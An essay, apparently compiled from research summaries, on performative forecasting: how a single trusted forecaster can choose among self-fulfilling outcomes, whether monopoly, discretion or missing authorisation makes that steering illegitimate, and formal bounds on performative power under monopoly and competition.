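# One trusted forecaster or several: where the illegitimate power to steer outcomes comes from

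## How one trusted forecast can choose between outcomes

A performative forecast is a published forecast that changes the outcome it is about, an effect called performativity. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which can make the bank fail. A forecast that comes true because it was published is called a self-fulfilling prophecy. Publication can also make a forecast fail, as when a forecast of light traffic on a road draws enough drivers to fill it. This is called a self-defeating prophecy. A rain forecast is not performative, because it does not affect whether it rains.

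*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry about forecasts that change outcomes to Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann. Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economists could not forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity and so change what it predicted. Most later writing responded by asking whether a forecaster can still be right once people react. A less familiar difficulty is that when two different forecasts would each come true if published, the forecaster who chooses between them also chooses the outcome.

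### Forecasts and the reactions to them

Philosophers often use the example of a wheat forecast, which Harel (2026) revisits in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. An agricultural economist predicts an oversupply of wheat and a fall in price. Growers believe the forecast and move land to other uses, so the oversupply never arrives and the price may even rise. By contrast, *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* describes how a poll can help produce the majority it reports, because some people shift towards whichever candidate or policy is ahead. Political scientists call this shift the bandwagon effect.

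In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) separated private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which people can react to. To study public predictions, we need the response function R, which gives the outcome R(x) that results from publishing each possible forecast x. A forecast is self-consistent when publishing it leads to the outcome it predicts, so that R(x) = x. Mathematicians call such an x a fixed point of R.

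*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two simple response functions that show how much depends on the shape of R. Let p be the probability of some event if the forecaster had no influence. In one function, which the paper calls drift, a forecast x changes the probability to αx + (1 − α)p, where α, a number from 0 to 1, measures the pull of the forecast. Suppose p is 30% and α is one half. A forecast of 70% then raises the probability to 50%, which is a large effect, but the forecast is still wrong. For any α below 1, only a forecast of 30% comes true, so the forecaster can't change the probability and also be right. At α = 1, every forecast from 0 to 100% comes true.

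The paper's other case is reversion, in which forecasts near certainty pull the probability back towards one half, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks assured. The probability becomes 0.5ψ + (1 − ψ)p, with ψ = 4(x − 0.5)². If p is 90%, the only self-consistent forecast is about 78%. A forecaster who wants to be right must therefore publish a lower number than the private one, but has no choice about which number to publish.

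### Why at least one forecast can come true

Grunberg and Modigliani answered Morgenstern with a theorem, as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts from the same year. At least one self-consistent forecast exists if the outcome lies between fixed limits and the response function is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

For a single quantity, the proof needs only a first course in calculus. Suppose the quantity is a share of the population, from 0 to 100%. If the forecast is 0%, the outcome cannot fall below it, so outcome minus forecast is zero or more. If the forecast is 100%, the outcome cannot exceed it, so the difference is zero or less. As the forecast rises from 0 to 100%, the difference never jumps, so it must equal zero at some forecast, and that forecast matches the outcome. Simon makes the argument with a drawing of a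 square, in which nobody can move a pencil from the left edge to the right edge without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil. For several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem proves that a matching forecast exists.

Harel thinks the continuity assumption fails in many important cases. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values. Newspapers round their forecasts, and buyers who accept $39.99 balk at $40. The ten-voter objection seems more formal than practical, since in a large electorate the steps are tiny and a near miss would satisfy everyone. Jumps at a threshold are more serious. Suppose 90% of a group that wants to avoid crowds turns up if the forecast attendance is below 50%, and 10% turns up otherwise. No forecast can come true, because any forecast below 50% brings 90% attendance and any other forecast brings 10%. *Conditional Forecasts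 and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls this problem the prophet's dilemma and offers conditional forecasts, which state what will happen if a given action is taken, as a way out.

The data a forecaster uses can also prevent a correct public prediction from existing. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found, in a general model of markets under uncertainty, that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

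A more recent paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), restores much of the optimism. It proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn to issue accurate forecasts however outcomes respond to them, even if the response jumps. However, the forecaster may randomise, and forecasts count as accurate if they match outcomes on average. In the crowd-avoiding society, a forecaster could toss a coin between "49%" and "50%". Attendance would average 50%, close to the average forecast, but each forecast would miss by about 40 points. Perdomo proves that this problem is general, since forecasts can pass demanding tests of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

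### Why more than one may

The theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast, but there may be more. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that there is exactly one if the outcome always changes by at most a fixed fraction of any change in the forecast (a Lipschitz constant below 1). There can be two only if the outcome moves at least as much as the forecast over some range.

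One trusted forecast can easily determine the outcome when people want to do what others do. Suppose a society is choosing between two incompatible technical standards, A and B. Ten per cent of people always take A, whatever the forecast, and another 10% never do. The other 80% want to be with the majority, so they take A if its forecast share is at least 50%. Everyone reads and trusts the same forecaster.

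| Published forecast for A | Share that then takes A | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 49% | 10% | 39 points |
| 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| 90% | 90% | 0 points |

Either of two forecasts, "10%" or "90%", would come true if the forecaster made it. The forecaster's steering power, meaning how far they can move the outcome by changing the forecast, is therefore 80 percentage points. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy still has this power, because both forecasts would be accurate.

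The 1954 theorem does not cover this example because the response is a step, so we have to find the two self-consistent forecasts by checking. We used a step only to keep the example simple. If the 80% instead have thresholds spread evenly from 40% to 60%, the response is continuous, the theorem applies, and there are three self-consistent forecasts: 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% forecast is fragile because each extra point of forecast between 40% and 60% adds four points of adoption, so a forecast of 51% produces 54%.

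Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sorts people in much the same way. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, "hermits" do the opposite, and some people cooperate or defect regardless. He gives bank runs as an example of a situation full of trackers, and traffic jams as an example of one full of hermits. He finds that when everyone in a group is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not. In the choice between A and B, the 80% would otherwise have to base their expectations on something else, perhaps last year's sales or a rumour, and they might settle on either standard. So there may be no fact about which standard will win until the forecast comes out, and the forecaster need not be hiding a true number behind the published one.

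### What a perfect record leaves out

The forecaster predicted that 90% of this society would take A, and 90% did. Had the forecaster predicted 10%, then 10% would have taken A, and the forecaster's record would look just as good a year later. Over ten separate choices of this kind, a forecaster could bring about any of 1,024 (2^10) different histories without making an error in any of them. The public therefore cannot tell from the forecaster's accuracy whether anyone steered it.

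Perdomo makes the same observation about forecasts that pass every statistical test on the observed data. Someone studying that data could conclude that the forecaster had no influence and was "just a great predictor". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why in general terms. Under performativity, a forecaster can achieve a small error by learning the world as it is or by steering it towards a state that the forecast fits, and the final error does not show how much each contributed.

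Other kinds of evidence could do better. Harel proposes comparing a theory's predictions from before people believed it with its predictions from afterwards. If the predictions were false before and true once people acted on them, the belief may well be the cause. This works for recurring forecasts, such as wheat prices, but is little help when a society adopts a standard only once. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that researchers can sometimes use past data to work out how people respond to predictions, for instance when the forecaster randomised them, but a forecaster with something to hide is unlikely to agree to that. The easiest way to check the choice between A and B is probably a survey asking people what they would do after a forecast of 10% and after one of 90%. It would show that the forecaster had a choice, but not why they chose as they did.

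### Why the sceptic goes along

A single person who sees through this power is still subject to it, because the choice between A and B is a coordination problem, in which each person's best action depends on what the others do and more than one stable outcome is possible. People look for a focal point, the option they settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. Almost anything conspicuous can serve as one, and a forecast that everybody reads is very conspicuous.

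Suppose a sceptic among the 80% is certain that the forecaster picked "90%" by tossing a coin. She still wants the standard that most people will use, and she knows that the others have read the forecast and will take A. Her own choice is too small to change the total, so if she takes B in protest, she ends up with the minority standard and the forecast comes true anyway. She has reason to take A because of what she expects other people to do, even if she has no respect for the forecaster. This requires a forecaster monopoly in the full sense, where nearly everyone relies on one forecaster and knows that the others do too. Her position would be different if she didn't know what the others relied on. It would also be different if she gained by avoiding the majority, as a driver may get an empty road by ignoring a route recommendation that everyone else follows.

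Large numbers of sceptics do make a difference. Suppose a quarter of the 80% distrust the forecaster and take B regardless. A forecast of 90% now produces 70%, so a forecaster who knows about the distrust will publish 70% and be right, and can still move the outcome by 60 points. If exactly half are distrustful, the highest forecast that comes true is 50%. Once more than half are, the only accurate forecast is 10%. The forecaster could still shift the outcome with a false forecast, but the error would be visible. Palacio-Vera criticises the 1954 model on the practical ground that a forecaster has to know how far people will believe a forecast before working out which forecast is correct, and may never find out.

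### One forecaster or several

All of this assumed a single trusted source, such as a central bank, a polling firm or an AI system, now that some AI systems forecast well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report Morgenstern's remark that the strength of performativity differs between a monopoly forecast and several competing ones. They use traffic to illustrate how competition can weaken it. A service that millions of drivers use can shape traffic, but if a competitor enters the market, the service's predictions reach fewer drivers and move fewer cars. This is plausible for roads, where each driver responds to one app and would rather avoid other drivers. It is less obvious for standards, where people also care which forecast everyone else is reading.

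The argument that this power is illegitimate and held by one party, so the monopoly should be broken up, combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether monopoly is the source of the wrong. If the problem is that nobody authorised the forecaster to choose between A and B, dividing the choice among four unauthorised forecasters may not solve it. The second is what forecaster plurality, with several forecasters each having a substantial following, would do. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) finds in a simple market model that competition reduces a firm's ability to steer people. But in a society that needs a common standard, rival forecasts might also confuse people, or divide them into rival coalitions working towards different outcomes. The third is whether legal limits would help, such as an antitrust-style cap on one forecaster's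 share of the audience. Someone could think plurality is good but doubt that a regulator can produce it, or think monopoly is harmless in itself but still want a cap as insurance against a bad forecaster.

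## Philosophical argument: what makes the steering illegitimate

The forecaster publishes "90%", standard A wins, and the people who preferred B later learn that a forecast of 10% would also have come true. They might object to the forecaster's monopoly, because they had nobody else to listen to. They might object to the forecaster's discretion to pick A when the facts allowed either standard. Or they might object that nobody authorised the forecaster to choose standards. These complaints are easy to confuse because a lone private forecaster with two self-consistent forecasts to choose from is open to all three, but they call for different remedies. Much of the philosophy that bears on them concerns masters, employers and governments, and applies to forecasters only by analogy.

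### Monopoly

The philosophical case against monopoly draws on theories of domination. According to the republican philosopher Philip Pettit, one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if they never do. The usual example is a slaveholder who leaves an enslaved person alone out of kindness or laziness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a "robustness requirement" that people are free only if they would be safe even from someone who wanted to interfere with them, so good behaviour up to now proves little. Frank Lovett, another republican, adds that the weaker party must depend on the relationship, meaning they could not leave it without unreasonable hardship.

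Pettit and Lovett built these theories around masters and rulers, but the argument applies quite well to forecasters. The 80% who want the majority standard depend on the one forecaster everyone reads. Even if that forecaster has always picked the better standard, only good character stops the forecaster from picking the worse one next time. A rival would give people an alternative, much as a second employer in a town gives workers some protection against the first.

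The analogy's weak point is that the forecaster removes no options and threatens nobody. Anyone can still take B, although they will find fewer people there. Pettit counts manipulation as well as force as interference, but a self-consistent forecast is true, and publishing something true is an unusual form of manipulation. Republican theorists also worry about "cheap domination", a definition so broad that everyone is always dominated and nobody has grounds for complaint. A famous singer may also tip a market by changing her brand of phone. The charge of domination is more convincing when the stakes are high and the forecaster can move the outcome repeatedly.

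In *Expert Failure*, the economist Roger Koppl instead opposes monopoly because it produces bad advice. He wants rival experts and free entry for new ones. In *Public health and expert failure* (2021), he defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion, which covers professional forecasters. He argues that experts have the same mixed motives as other people, and that incentives bias even their honest work. An econometrician will often search harder for a mistake when a result is unwelcome than when it is welcome. Each expert also sees the world from one narrow place in the division of labour. In a passage that Garzarelli and Infantino quote in Cosmos + Taxis' *Symposium on Roger Koppl's Expert Failure* (2019), Koppl claims that only genuine rivalry among more experts can reduce this kind of bias. Rivals have to anticipate each other's opinions and explain to the client why their own is better.

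Koppl's main example involves forecasting. SAGE, the group of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies, reviewed models from three independent teams during the 2009 flu pandemic and stressed the uncertainty to ministers. By May 2020 the government described SAGE's role as giving "unified scientific advice". Koppl thinks this structure makes bad advice more likely. He admits that examples of SAGE's failures are often contested, but he considers its neglect of the economic costs of lockdown well documented. He blames this neglect partly on the absence of economists from the core group. But that is a reason to include more disciplines, and a single forecaster could do so by hiring people from them.

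A bigger gap in applying Koppl's theory to steering is that a forecaster can steer people without failing in the theory's sense. *Cascading expert failure* (2022), which uses his framework, says that an expert fails when the advice leaves the buyer worse off than the buyer expected. People who read "90%" expected most others to take A, and most others did. Competition is a remedy for error, but a forecaster who chooses between two forecasts that would both come true has made no error. Competition may still be most useful here because a rival could point out that "10%" would also have come true, which a lone forecaster has little reason to mention.

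Koppl also distinguishes experts who advise from experts who decide, and he sees the greatest danger where a monopoly expert decides, as a central bank does with monetary policy. If publishing "90%" is enough to make the probability 90%, a forecaster who seems only to advise is in effect deciding. One of Koppl's examples is the Roman augurs, whose reading of the flight of birds influenced whether the army attacked. Rival augurs would have broken the monopoly, but augury would still have influenced whether Rome went to war.

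### Discretion

People defer to forecasters because forecasters know things that they don't. When either of two forecasts would come true if published, the forecaster's knowledge narrows the choice to those two but gives no reason to prefer either. The forecaster has to choose on some other basis, such as taste, a client's interests or the starting value in a piece of software, and the public then treats the choice as a finding. On this view, adding forecasters doesn't help, because each of them faces the same choice and has no expert grounds for making it.

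King and Mertens come closest to this argument in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*. They write directly about predictors, including automated ones, and ask what is wrong with self-fulfilling predictions apart from any bad outcomes. Much of their answer concerns what they call a process mistake, which is to treat something as independent of your activity when your activity influences it. Lenders, for example, treat credit risk as a fact about the borrower, although a poor score makes borrowing more expensive and default more likely. Readers of the forecast for A make the same mistake if they think A's share was heading for 90% regardless.

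The forecaster may be making the same mistake. A forecasting system could settle on "90%" because its first guess happened to be high, while its operators believe they are measuring demand. Nobody would have used their discretion over the outcome, or even known they had it. It would be wrong to say that someone imposed their preferences on the public, although the public would still have ended up with A for no good reason. King and Mertens think most self-fulfilling predictions are unintended in this way.

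Discretion is also too common to be wrong in itself. Koppl gives the example of a baseball umpire, who may know no more than anyone else on the field but is still needed to say which balls were fair. Judges and exam boards choose among defensible options all the time. A forecaster can't avoid discretion by staying silent, since that is a choice to leave the outcome to some other cue. If the steering is illegitimate, the obvious candidate for the reason is concealment, because a forecaster who publishes "90%" appears to be reporting a fact, whereas an umpire makes calls in the open.

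Disclosing the forecaster's choice would end the concealment, but it might not end the steering. King and Mertens argue that when everyone involved knows a prediction is meant to make itself true, it stops being a prediction and becomes a step towards shaping events. They conclude that anyone who deliberately fulfils a prediction relies on other people's confusion. But in the choice between A and B, the sceptic described earlier knew what the forecaster had done and took A anyway, and equally well-informed people could all reason as she did. King and Mertens could reply that the number would then be an announcement and no longer a forecast. That seems right, but an announcement can still determine the outcome. Disclosure would let people see that someone is deciding for all of them and question that person's right to do so.

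### Missing authorisation

People often accept political power that is concentrated and discretionary. A finance minister has no competitor in office and makes many choices that the evidence doesn't settle. People accept this because someone appointed the minister under known rules, can demand reasons and can dismiss the minister. They wouldn't accept a dozen private individuals setting taxes, however fiercely those individuals competed. Applied to forecasters, the argument is that choosing between A and B is a public decision, so whoever makes it needs a mandate and has to answer for the result.

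King and Mertens explain why the second of these requirements is so hard to meet. If asked to justify the outcome, the predictor will reply that they were only predicting it, and the person who acted on the prediction will reply that they were only responding to what was coming. Each answer makes sense to the person giving it, so nobody is answerable. A self-fulfilling prediction also matches the outcome, so there is no error signal, which would normally prompt an inquiry.

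King and Mertens illustrate this with police captains who receive daily predictions of crime hotspots that a software bug has made essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted places, the patrols record more crime there, and she finds the predictions largely confirmed. Another rotates her officers through the hotspots without changing how many go, and soon notices that the predictions are wrong. A third keeps officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, and she also finds that the predictions don't match the crime recorded. Only the first captain gets no warning, because her own actions made the predictions come true. She is likely to trust the next batch more, a process King and Mertens call a credibility feedback loop.

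A city with all three captains could compare their results and find the bug, so some variety in how people use predictions is valuable. A society that chooses a standard only once can't make this comparison. Because an overseer can't find the problem by checking accuracy, they would have to ask which other forecasts would have come true and why the forecaster didn't choose them.

Another of King and Mertens's examples suggests that self-fulfilment can be acceptable when somebody takes responsibility for the decision. Doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma, withdraw life support because of that prognosis and the patient's interests, and the patient dies. King and Mertens think the doctors can be held somewhat accountable because they knew what withdrawing support would lead to. They add that the doctors will never learn from these deaths whether the prognostic test was accurate.

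Joseph Raz offers a way to justify power without a vote. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people follow their own reasons better by obeying it than by judging for themselves, and that it should base its decisions on the reasons that already apply to those people. Neither condition requires an election or more than one authority. Raz was writing about practical authority in general, especially the law, and he saw solving coordination problems as one of its uses. For those problems, his account if anything supports concentrating authority, because an authority can only coordinate people if most of them follow it.

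A forecaster who helps the 80% to settle on one standard seems to pass Raz's main test, since each of them wants to be with the majority and following the forecast puts them there. But a forecast of "10%" would pass just as easily, so the forecaster cannot use the test to choose which to publish. His requirement about reasons helps more. If A would serve its users better than B, an authority should pick A for that reason, so a forecaster who picks B because they own shares in it fails the requirement. The difficulty comes when people disagree about which standard is better, perhaps because A suits large firms and B suits small ones. A vote gives the losers an equal say, which they do not get when a forecaster judges on their behalf, however carefully.

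Forecasters also fit Raz's account of authority awkwardly because they don't claim authority over anyone's conduct. Raz thought that authorities characteristically claim a right to be obeyed, which invites people to ask what justifies that claim. A forecaster claims only to know what will happen, and so can easily gain as much influence as a ruler without ever having to defend a right to rule.

### Four test cases

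To pull the diagnoses apart, we can vary the number of forecasters, the choice they have and the source of their mandate.

| Case | Is monopoly the wrong? | Is discretion the wrong? | Is missing authorisation the wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster, with only one self-consistent forecast | Some wrong remains, since the forecaster could still mislead | No wrong | No wrong if the forecast is honest |
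| Five forecasters, each with a choice | Little wrong if they are independent | Wrong | Wrong |
| One forecaster, under a rule that citizens voted for | Divided: citizens have control but no alternative | No wrong if the rule is precise | No wrong |
| One forecaster, who decides by public lottery | Divided: depends on the definition of arbitrary power | No wrong | Wrong |

**One forecaster, one self-consistent forecast.** In the earlier example, a candidate's supporters stay at home if victory looks assured, and only a forecast of about 78% comes true. An honest pollster with a monopoly has to publish that number. Any other honest pollster would publish it too, so the monopolist makes no choice that anyone could object to, and needs little authority beyond being given the job. A strict republican would still be uneasy, because the pollster could shift the vote by publishing a false number.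 Most people would probably be content with some auditing, since the result would show that the number was wrong. If that is right, the monopoly looks more like a risk to guard against than a wrong already done.

When five forecasters each have a choice, the 80% take whichever standard most of the five favour. If four of them split evenly, the fifth decides the outcome; otherwise the group decides it together. Nobody outside the group gains a say, so someone who objects to unauthorised decisions will see little improvement.

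It is harder to say whether the five forecasters dominate the public. Any collection of people could gang up on someone, so counting every such collection as a dominator would again make domination too common. Pettit and Christian List therefore hold that a group dominates only if its members are organised to act together. Lovett also counts a "latent team", whose members can already rely on each other to join in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two cases. A class of students could in theory drive out their professor, but they have no understanding that they would. When a homeless person walks into an expensive restaurant, the diners and staff can expect each other's support in removing him. Five forecasters who watch each other and routinely converge are more like the diners and staff than the students. If they work in isolation, they are not a latent team, so on Lovett's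 view there is no dominator.

Some philosophers would find domination even there. Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan argue that laws, norms and customs can dominate people without any particular person doing so. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* argues that workers can have reasonable alternatives and still be subject to structural domination. By analogy, readers who can choose among five forecasters may still have to live with the combined effects of all five. People who think domination means being at the mercy of someone's will are likely to prefer five forecasters to one, but those who care about who gets to decide may see no difference.

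Suppose citizens vote that a single forecaster must, whenever several forecasts would come true, publish the one in which the cheaper standard wins. If the rule is clear and they can enforce it, the forecaster has a mandate and no remaining choice. Koppl would still object that a monopolist makes more mistakes, for instance about which forecasts would come true. Pettit would have much less to object to, because his mature theory opposes power that the people subject to it don't control, and here they do control it. The argument from domination is therefore an argument against uncontrolled power rather than monopoly itself, even though it looked like the best argument against monopoly. Competition and voting are both possible ways to control that power.

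A vague rule would achieve much less. In late 2020, the British government ordered pubs in some areas to close unless they served "substantial meals", and nobody seemed able to say whether a scotch egg counted. Koppl uses the episode to show that a phrase can work in everyday life but fail as a general rule. An instruction to publish "whichever forecast is best for the public" would return most of the discretion to the forecaster. Another problem is that some people will have voted for a different rule. Most democrats think that a fair vote binds the losers, but some might resist a vote that settled in advance which standard, or which candidate, a forecast would favour.

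**One forecaster, who decides by public lottery.** The forecaster tosses a coin on television to choose between "10%" and "90%", having promised to publish whichever comes up. The forecaster's only discretion was in deciding to hold a lottery and to use equal odds. The authorisation is still missing, so this is the only one of the four cases where the two diagnoses differ. Republican theorists also disagree about whether the power is arbitrary. Lovett regards power as arbitrary when nothing constrains it, and a binding lottery is a constraint. On Pettit's mature view, power is arbitrary unless the people affected control it, and here they don't. On his earlier view, it was arbitrary unless something forced it to follow their interests, which a coin toss doesn't do.

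Intuitions seem to depend on the stakes. If a forecaster is choosing between two equally good standards, tossing a coin is fair to both sides and may even be better than using their own judgement. But suppose a sound bank will survive if the forecaster predicts survival and collapse if they predict collapse. Tossing a coin over the depositors' savings would be outrageous, even in public. Discretion can't explain the outrage, because the coin removes the forecaster's preferences from the choice. One explanation is that the forecaster had no right to expose the depositors to that gamble. Another, closer to Raz, is that the choice had a right answer and the forecaster ignored it. The forecaster's monopoly explains it least well, since a panel of five forecasters who tossed the same coin would be no better.

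### "Nobody has to listen"

A defender could reply that the forecaster's power is overstated. The forecaster cannot coerce anyone, and its customers are free to leave. People read the forecasts because they find them useful, and if they stopped, the forecaster would immediately lose its power.

This is true of the public as a whole but not of any one person in it, as the sceptic's position showed. Harel argues that a prediction is self-fulfilling only in relation to the people who react to it, and the sceptic can withdraw only her own reaction. The nineteenth-century labour republicans made a similar argument about wage work. Workers could leave any particular employer, but they had to find another because the privileged few owned the land and the tools. The comparison is limited, since a worker without a job may go hungry, while the sceptic only risks owning the less popular standard.

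Markets in advice are also easier to defend when the buyer bears the consequences of a mistake. In his preface to the Cosmos + Taxis symposium, William Butos argues that a client who buys bad advice in a market suffers the consequences, while a bad government policy harms many people who had no part in it. Performative forecasts resemble the policy in this respect, even when a private firm sells them. The 10% who would never take A can ignore the forecaster completely and still end up with a minority standard.

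People also sometimes trust a forecaster without having judged it reliable. King and Mertens list several other reasons why people believe a prediction, such as the predictor's reputation, wishful thinking, or the fact that others already rely on it. The forecaster's steering can also increase people's trust in it, through the same feedback loop that misled the police captain. *Managing Contagion*, a paper on expert advice during COVID-19, holds followers partly responsible because they give an opinion authority that it would not otherwise have. That seems fair for the first people to follow a forecaster, but less fair for those who follow it once everyone else does.

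The defender can make a better comparison with the local language or currency, which nobody can opt out of alone either. Few people feel dominated by English, and if being unable to leave alone were enough for illegitimacy, most conventions would be illegitimate. But a convention mostly stays the same once settled, while a forecaster can choose afresh with each new question. People also agreed to rely on the forecaster to predict which standard would win, and it doesn't follow that they agreed to let the forecaster pick the winner. They could consent to both only if they knew there was a choice to make, and they can't learn that from a perfect record.

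### Who may supply a common forecast

The focal forecast that steers the 80% also gives them something to coordinate on, which they need. It is what economists call a public good, because it is hard to keep anyone from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. It also becomes more useful as more people rely on it, so breaking it up could destroy something valuable.

*Managing Contagion* considers experts whose opinions are self-fulfilling. It argues that when different groups trust different experts, each group follows its own idea of the public good as if the others didn't exist. Because disease spreads between groups, this divided response can be worse than a shared one. The author accepts Koppl's warning about the power of experts but doubts that competition always makes that power harmless.

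The paper's worked example supports a slightly different conclusion. It compares people who can work from home and have good health insurance with people who must go out to work and have little or no insurance. The first group feels safe enough to ignore public health advice, and the second can't afford to follow it. Both end up listening to the same politicians, who play down the danger, instead of to public health officials. The harm therefore comes from both groups settling on the same bad source, not from rival coalitions working towards different outcomes. Because the example is based on reasoning about incentives and includes no data on whom people trusted, it shows how having several experts could make things worse but not how often this happens.

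Even if a society needs one focal forecast, that doesn't give any particular forecaster the right to supply it. Everyone needs to drive on the same side of the road, but this doesn't entitle the largest car maker to choose the side. A forecaster usually becomes focal through past accuracy, good marketing or an early start, none of which qualifies it to choose between outcomes A and B. Governments can authorise a single source, as they do with weather services and budget offices, but permission to forecast need not include permission to choose among outcomes.

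*Managing Contagion* proposes a more demanding standard from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A society's rules and institutions are legitimate if they come out of public reasoning that is inclusive and free of coercion. The author thinks it is easier to recognise when those conditions fail than when they hold. Habermas was writing about law and democracy, and the paper extends his conditions to disputes over expert advice. For the choice between A and B, they would require at least that B's supporters could learn of the choice and argue their case before the forecast came out. That is realistic for a technical standard that takes years to adopt, but a bank run can be over in a day, so any public reasoning about what a forecaster should do would have to happen beforehand.

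People might also keep a common focal point without letting the forecaster choose it. The forecaster could report that "10%" and "90%" would each come true if announced. Since the forecaster's knowledge can't settle which to announce, an accountable body with a mandate could then choose one and announce it. This would work only if people followed that body as closely as they had followed the forecaster. Otherwise they would look for another cue, and whoever supplied it would have the same power to steer the outcome.

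## Formal models: steering power under monopoly and competition

Whether a second forecaster weakens the first depends partly on how we measure steering power and partly on why people follow forecasts. Hardt and colleagues propose a measure called performative power and use it to compare a monopolist with competing firms. They have in mind digital platforms such as video sites, whose predictions determine what each visitor sees. Public forecasters differ from these firms in ways that matter for the results, so we need to see how the proofs work before applying their conclusions to forecasters.

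### Measuring the power

The definition compares what people do now with what they would do if the firm acted differently:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that the firm could cause with one action. The sum runs over U, the set of people who deal with the firm, and |U| is their number. F is the set of actions open to the firm, such as the forecasts it could publish. For each person u, z(u) is what they do now and z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm took action f. The function dist measures the distance between the two, E averages over chance, and "sup" gives the largest value over all actions in F.

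In the choice between standards A and B, let z(u) be 1 for someone who takes A and 0 for someone who takes B. If the forecaster has been publishing "10%", a switch to "90%" would change the choices of 80% of people, so P = 0.8. This matches the steering power of 80 percentage points, but the two measures can differ. If a forecast moved a million people from A to B and another million from B to A, the shares would stay the same, but performative power would include all two million changes.

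What the formula measures depends on which forecasts F includes. For the pollster, only a forecast of about 78% would come true. If F includes every number the pollster could print, the formula measures the power to mislead, and the pollster has some. If F includes only forecasts that would come true, it measures the power to choose among them, and the pollster has none, whereas the forecaster choosing between A and B still has 0.8.

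### Learning and steering

Let Loss(x | x₀) be the average penalty for error that forecast x would incur in the world that forecast x₀ brings about. If the last published forecast was x₀, then the penalty for publishing x is

Loss(x | x) = Loss(x | x₀) + [Loss(x | x) − Loss(x | x₀)]

The first term on the right depends on how well x fits the world as it is, and a forecaster reduces it by learning. The bracket is the change in the penalty caused by people's reactions to x. A forecaster reduces it by steering, which means moving the world towards a state that is easier to predict.

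In the earlier drift example, an event has a natural probability of 30% and a published forecast pulls that probability halfway towards itself. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who publishes 30% is right about the probability and has an average penalty of 0.21. Scored against the same outcomes, a forecast of 0% does worse, with an average penalty of 0.30. But publishing 0% lowers the probability to 15%, so the average penalty is only 0.15. The steering forecaster is off by 15 percentage points and still scores better than the honest one, because the event has become less uncertain.

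In this example the forecast of 30% is performatively stable, meaning that no other forecast would do better on the data the 30% forecast produces. The forecast of 0% is performatively optimal, meaning that it has the lowest penalty once people's reactions are counted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a forecaster can check stability by refitting the model to current data and seeing whether any other forecast does better. Checking optimality is harder, because the forecaster generally can't tell from current data how a different forecast would have done. They compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe.

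Proposition 1 of Hardt and colleagues limits what a firm can gain by steering:

Loss after learning ≤ lowest possible loss + 4·L_z·P

L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the proof, any action moves the data by at most P from where they are now, so the data that two different actions produce are at most 2P apart. Comparing the learned model with the optimal one involves two such differences, which gives 4P. A firm with almost no performative power can therefore do nearly as well by just learning.

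The bound is much less informative when power is large. In the example, a forecaster who has been publishing 30% could shift the probability by up to 35 points, so the bound on the gain is 1.4, while the actual gain was 0.06. In the choice between A and B, performative power is 0.8 but steering doesn't improve accuracy, so the forecaster would need another motive, such as owning shares in A. The proof also covers that case if the loss is defined as the share of people who take B.

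### What limits a monopolist

To study markets, Hardt and colleagues use a model called strategic classification, in which people alter their data to get a favourable decision. For a monopolist they prove that

P ≤ 2LΔγ

Here γ is the value to a person of a favourable decision, and β is the value of their best alternative to the firm's service. Δγ is γ − β, or zero if the alternative is better. L is the largest change in behaviour, as measured by dist, that a person can make per unit of cost. Nobody will incur a cost above Δγ to satisfy the firm. So, measured in cost, a person's present position and any position the firm could push them to are each within Δγ of where they started, and at most 2Δγ apart.

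Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, with equal numbers at every score. The chance of repayment rises steadily from zero at a score of 0 to 80% at a score of 100. A repaid loan earns the lender as much as a default costs, so the lender wants to lend to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, which means a score of 62.5 or more. Applicants can use tricks to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, and they are willing to raise them by up to 10 points to get a loan.

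A lender that learns from old data sets the cutoff at 62.5, and everyone who started at 52.5 or above gets a loan. A lender that steers sets it at 72.5, and only those who started at 62.5 or above find it worthwhile to reach the cutoff. Hardt and colleagues derive the general result that the steering cutoff exceeds the learned one by exactly Δγ. The lender that steers gets the borrowers it wanted, but for the applicant who started at 62.5, reaching the cutoff uses up the loan's whole value.

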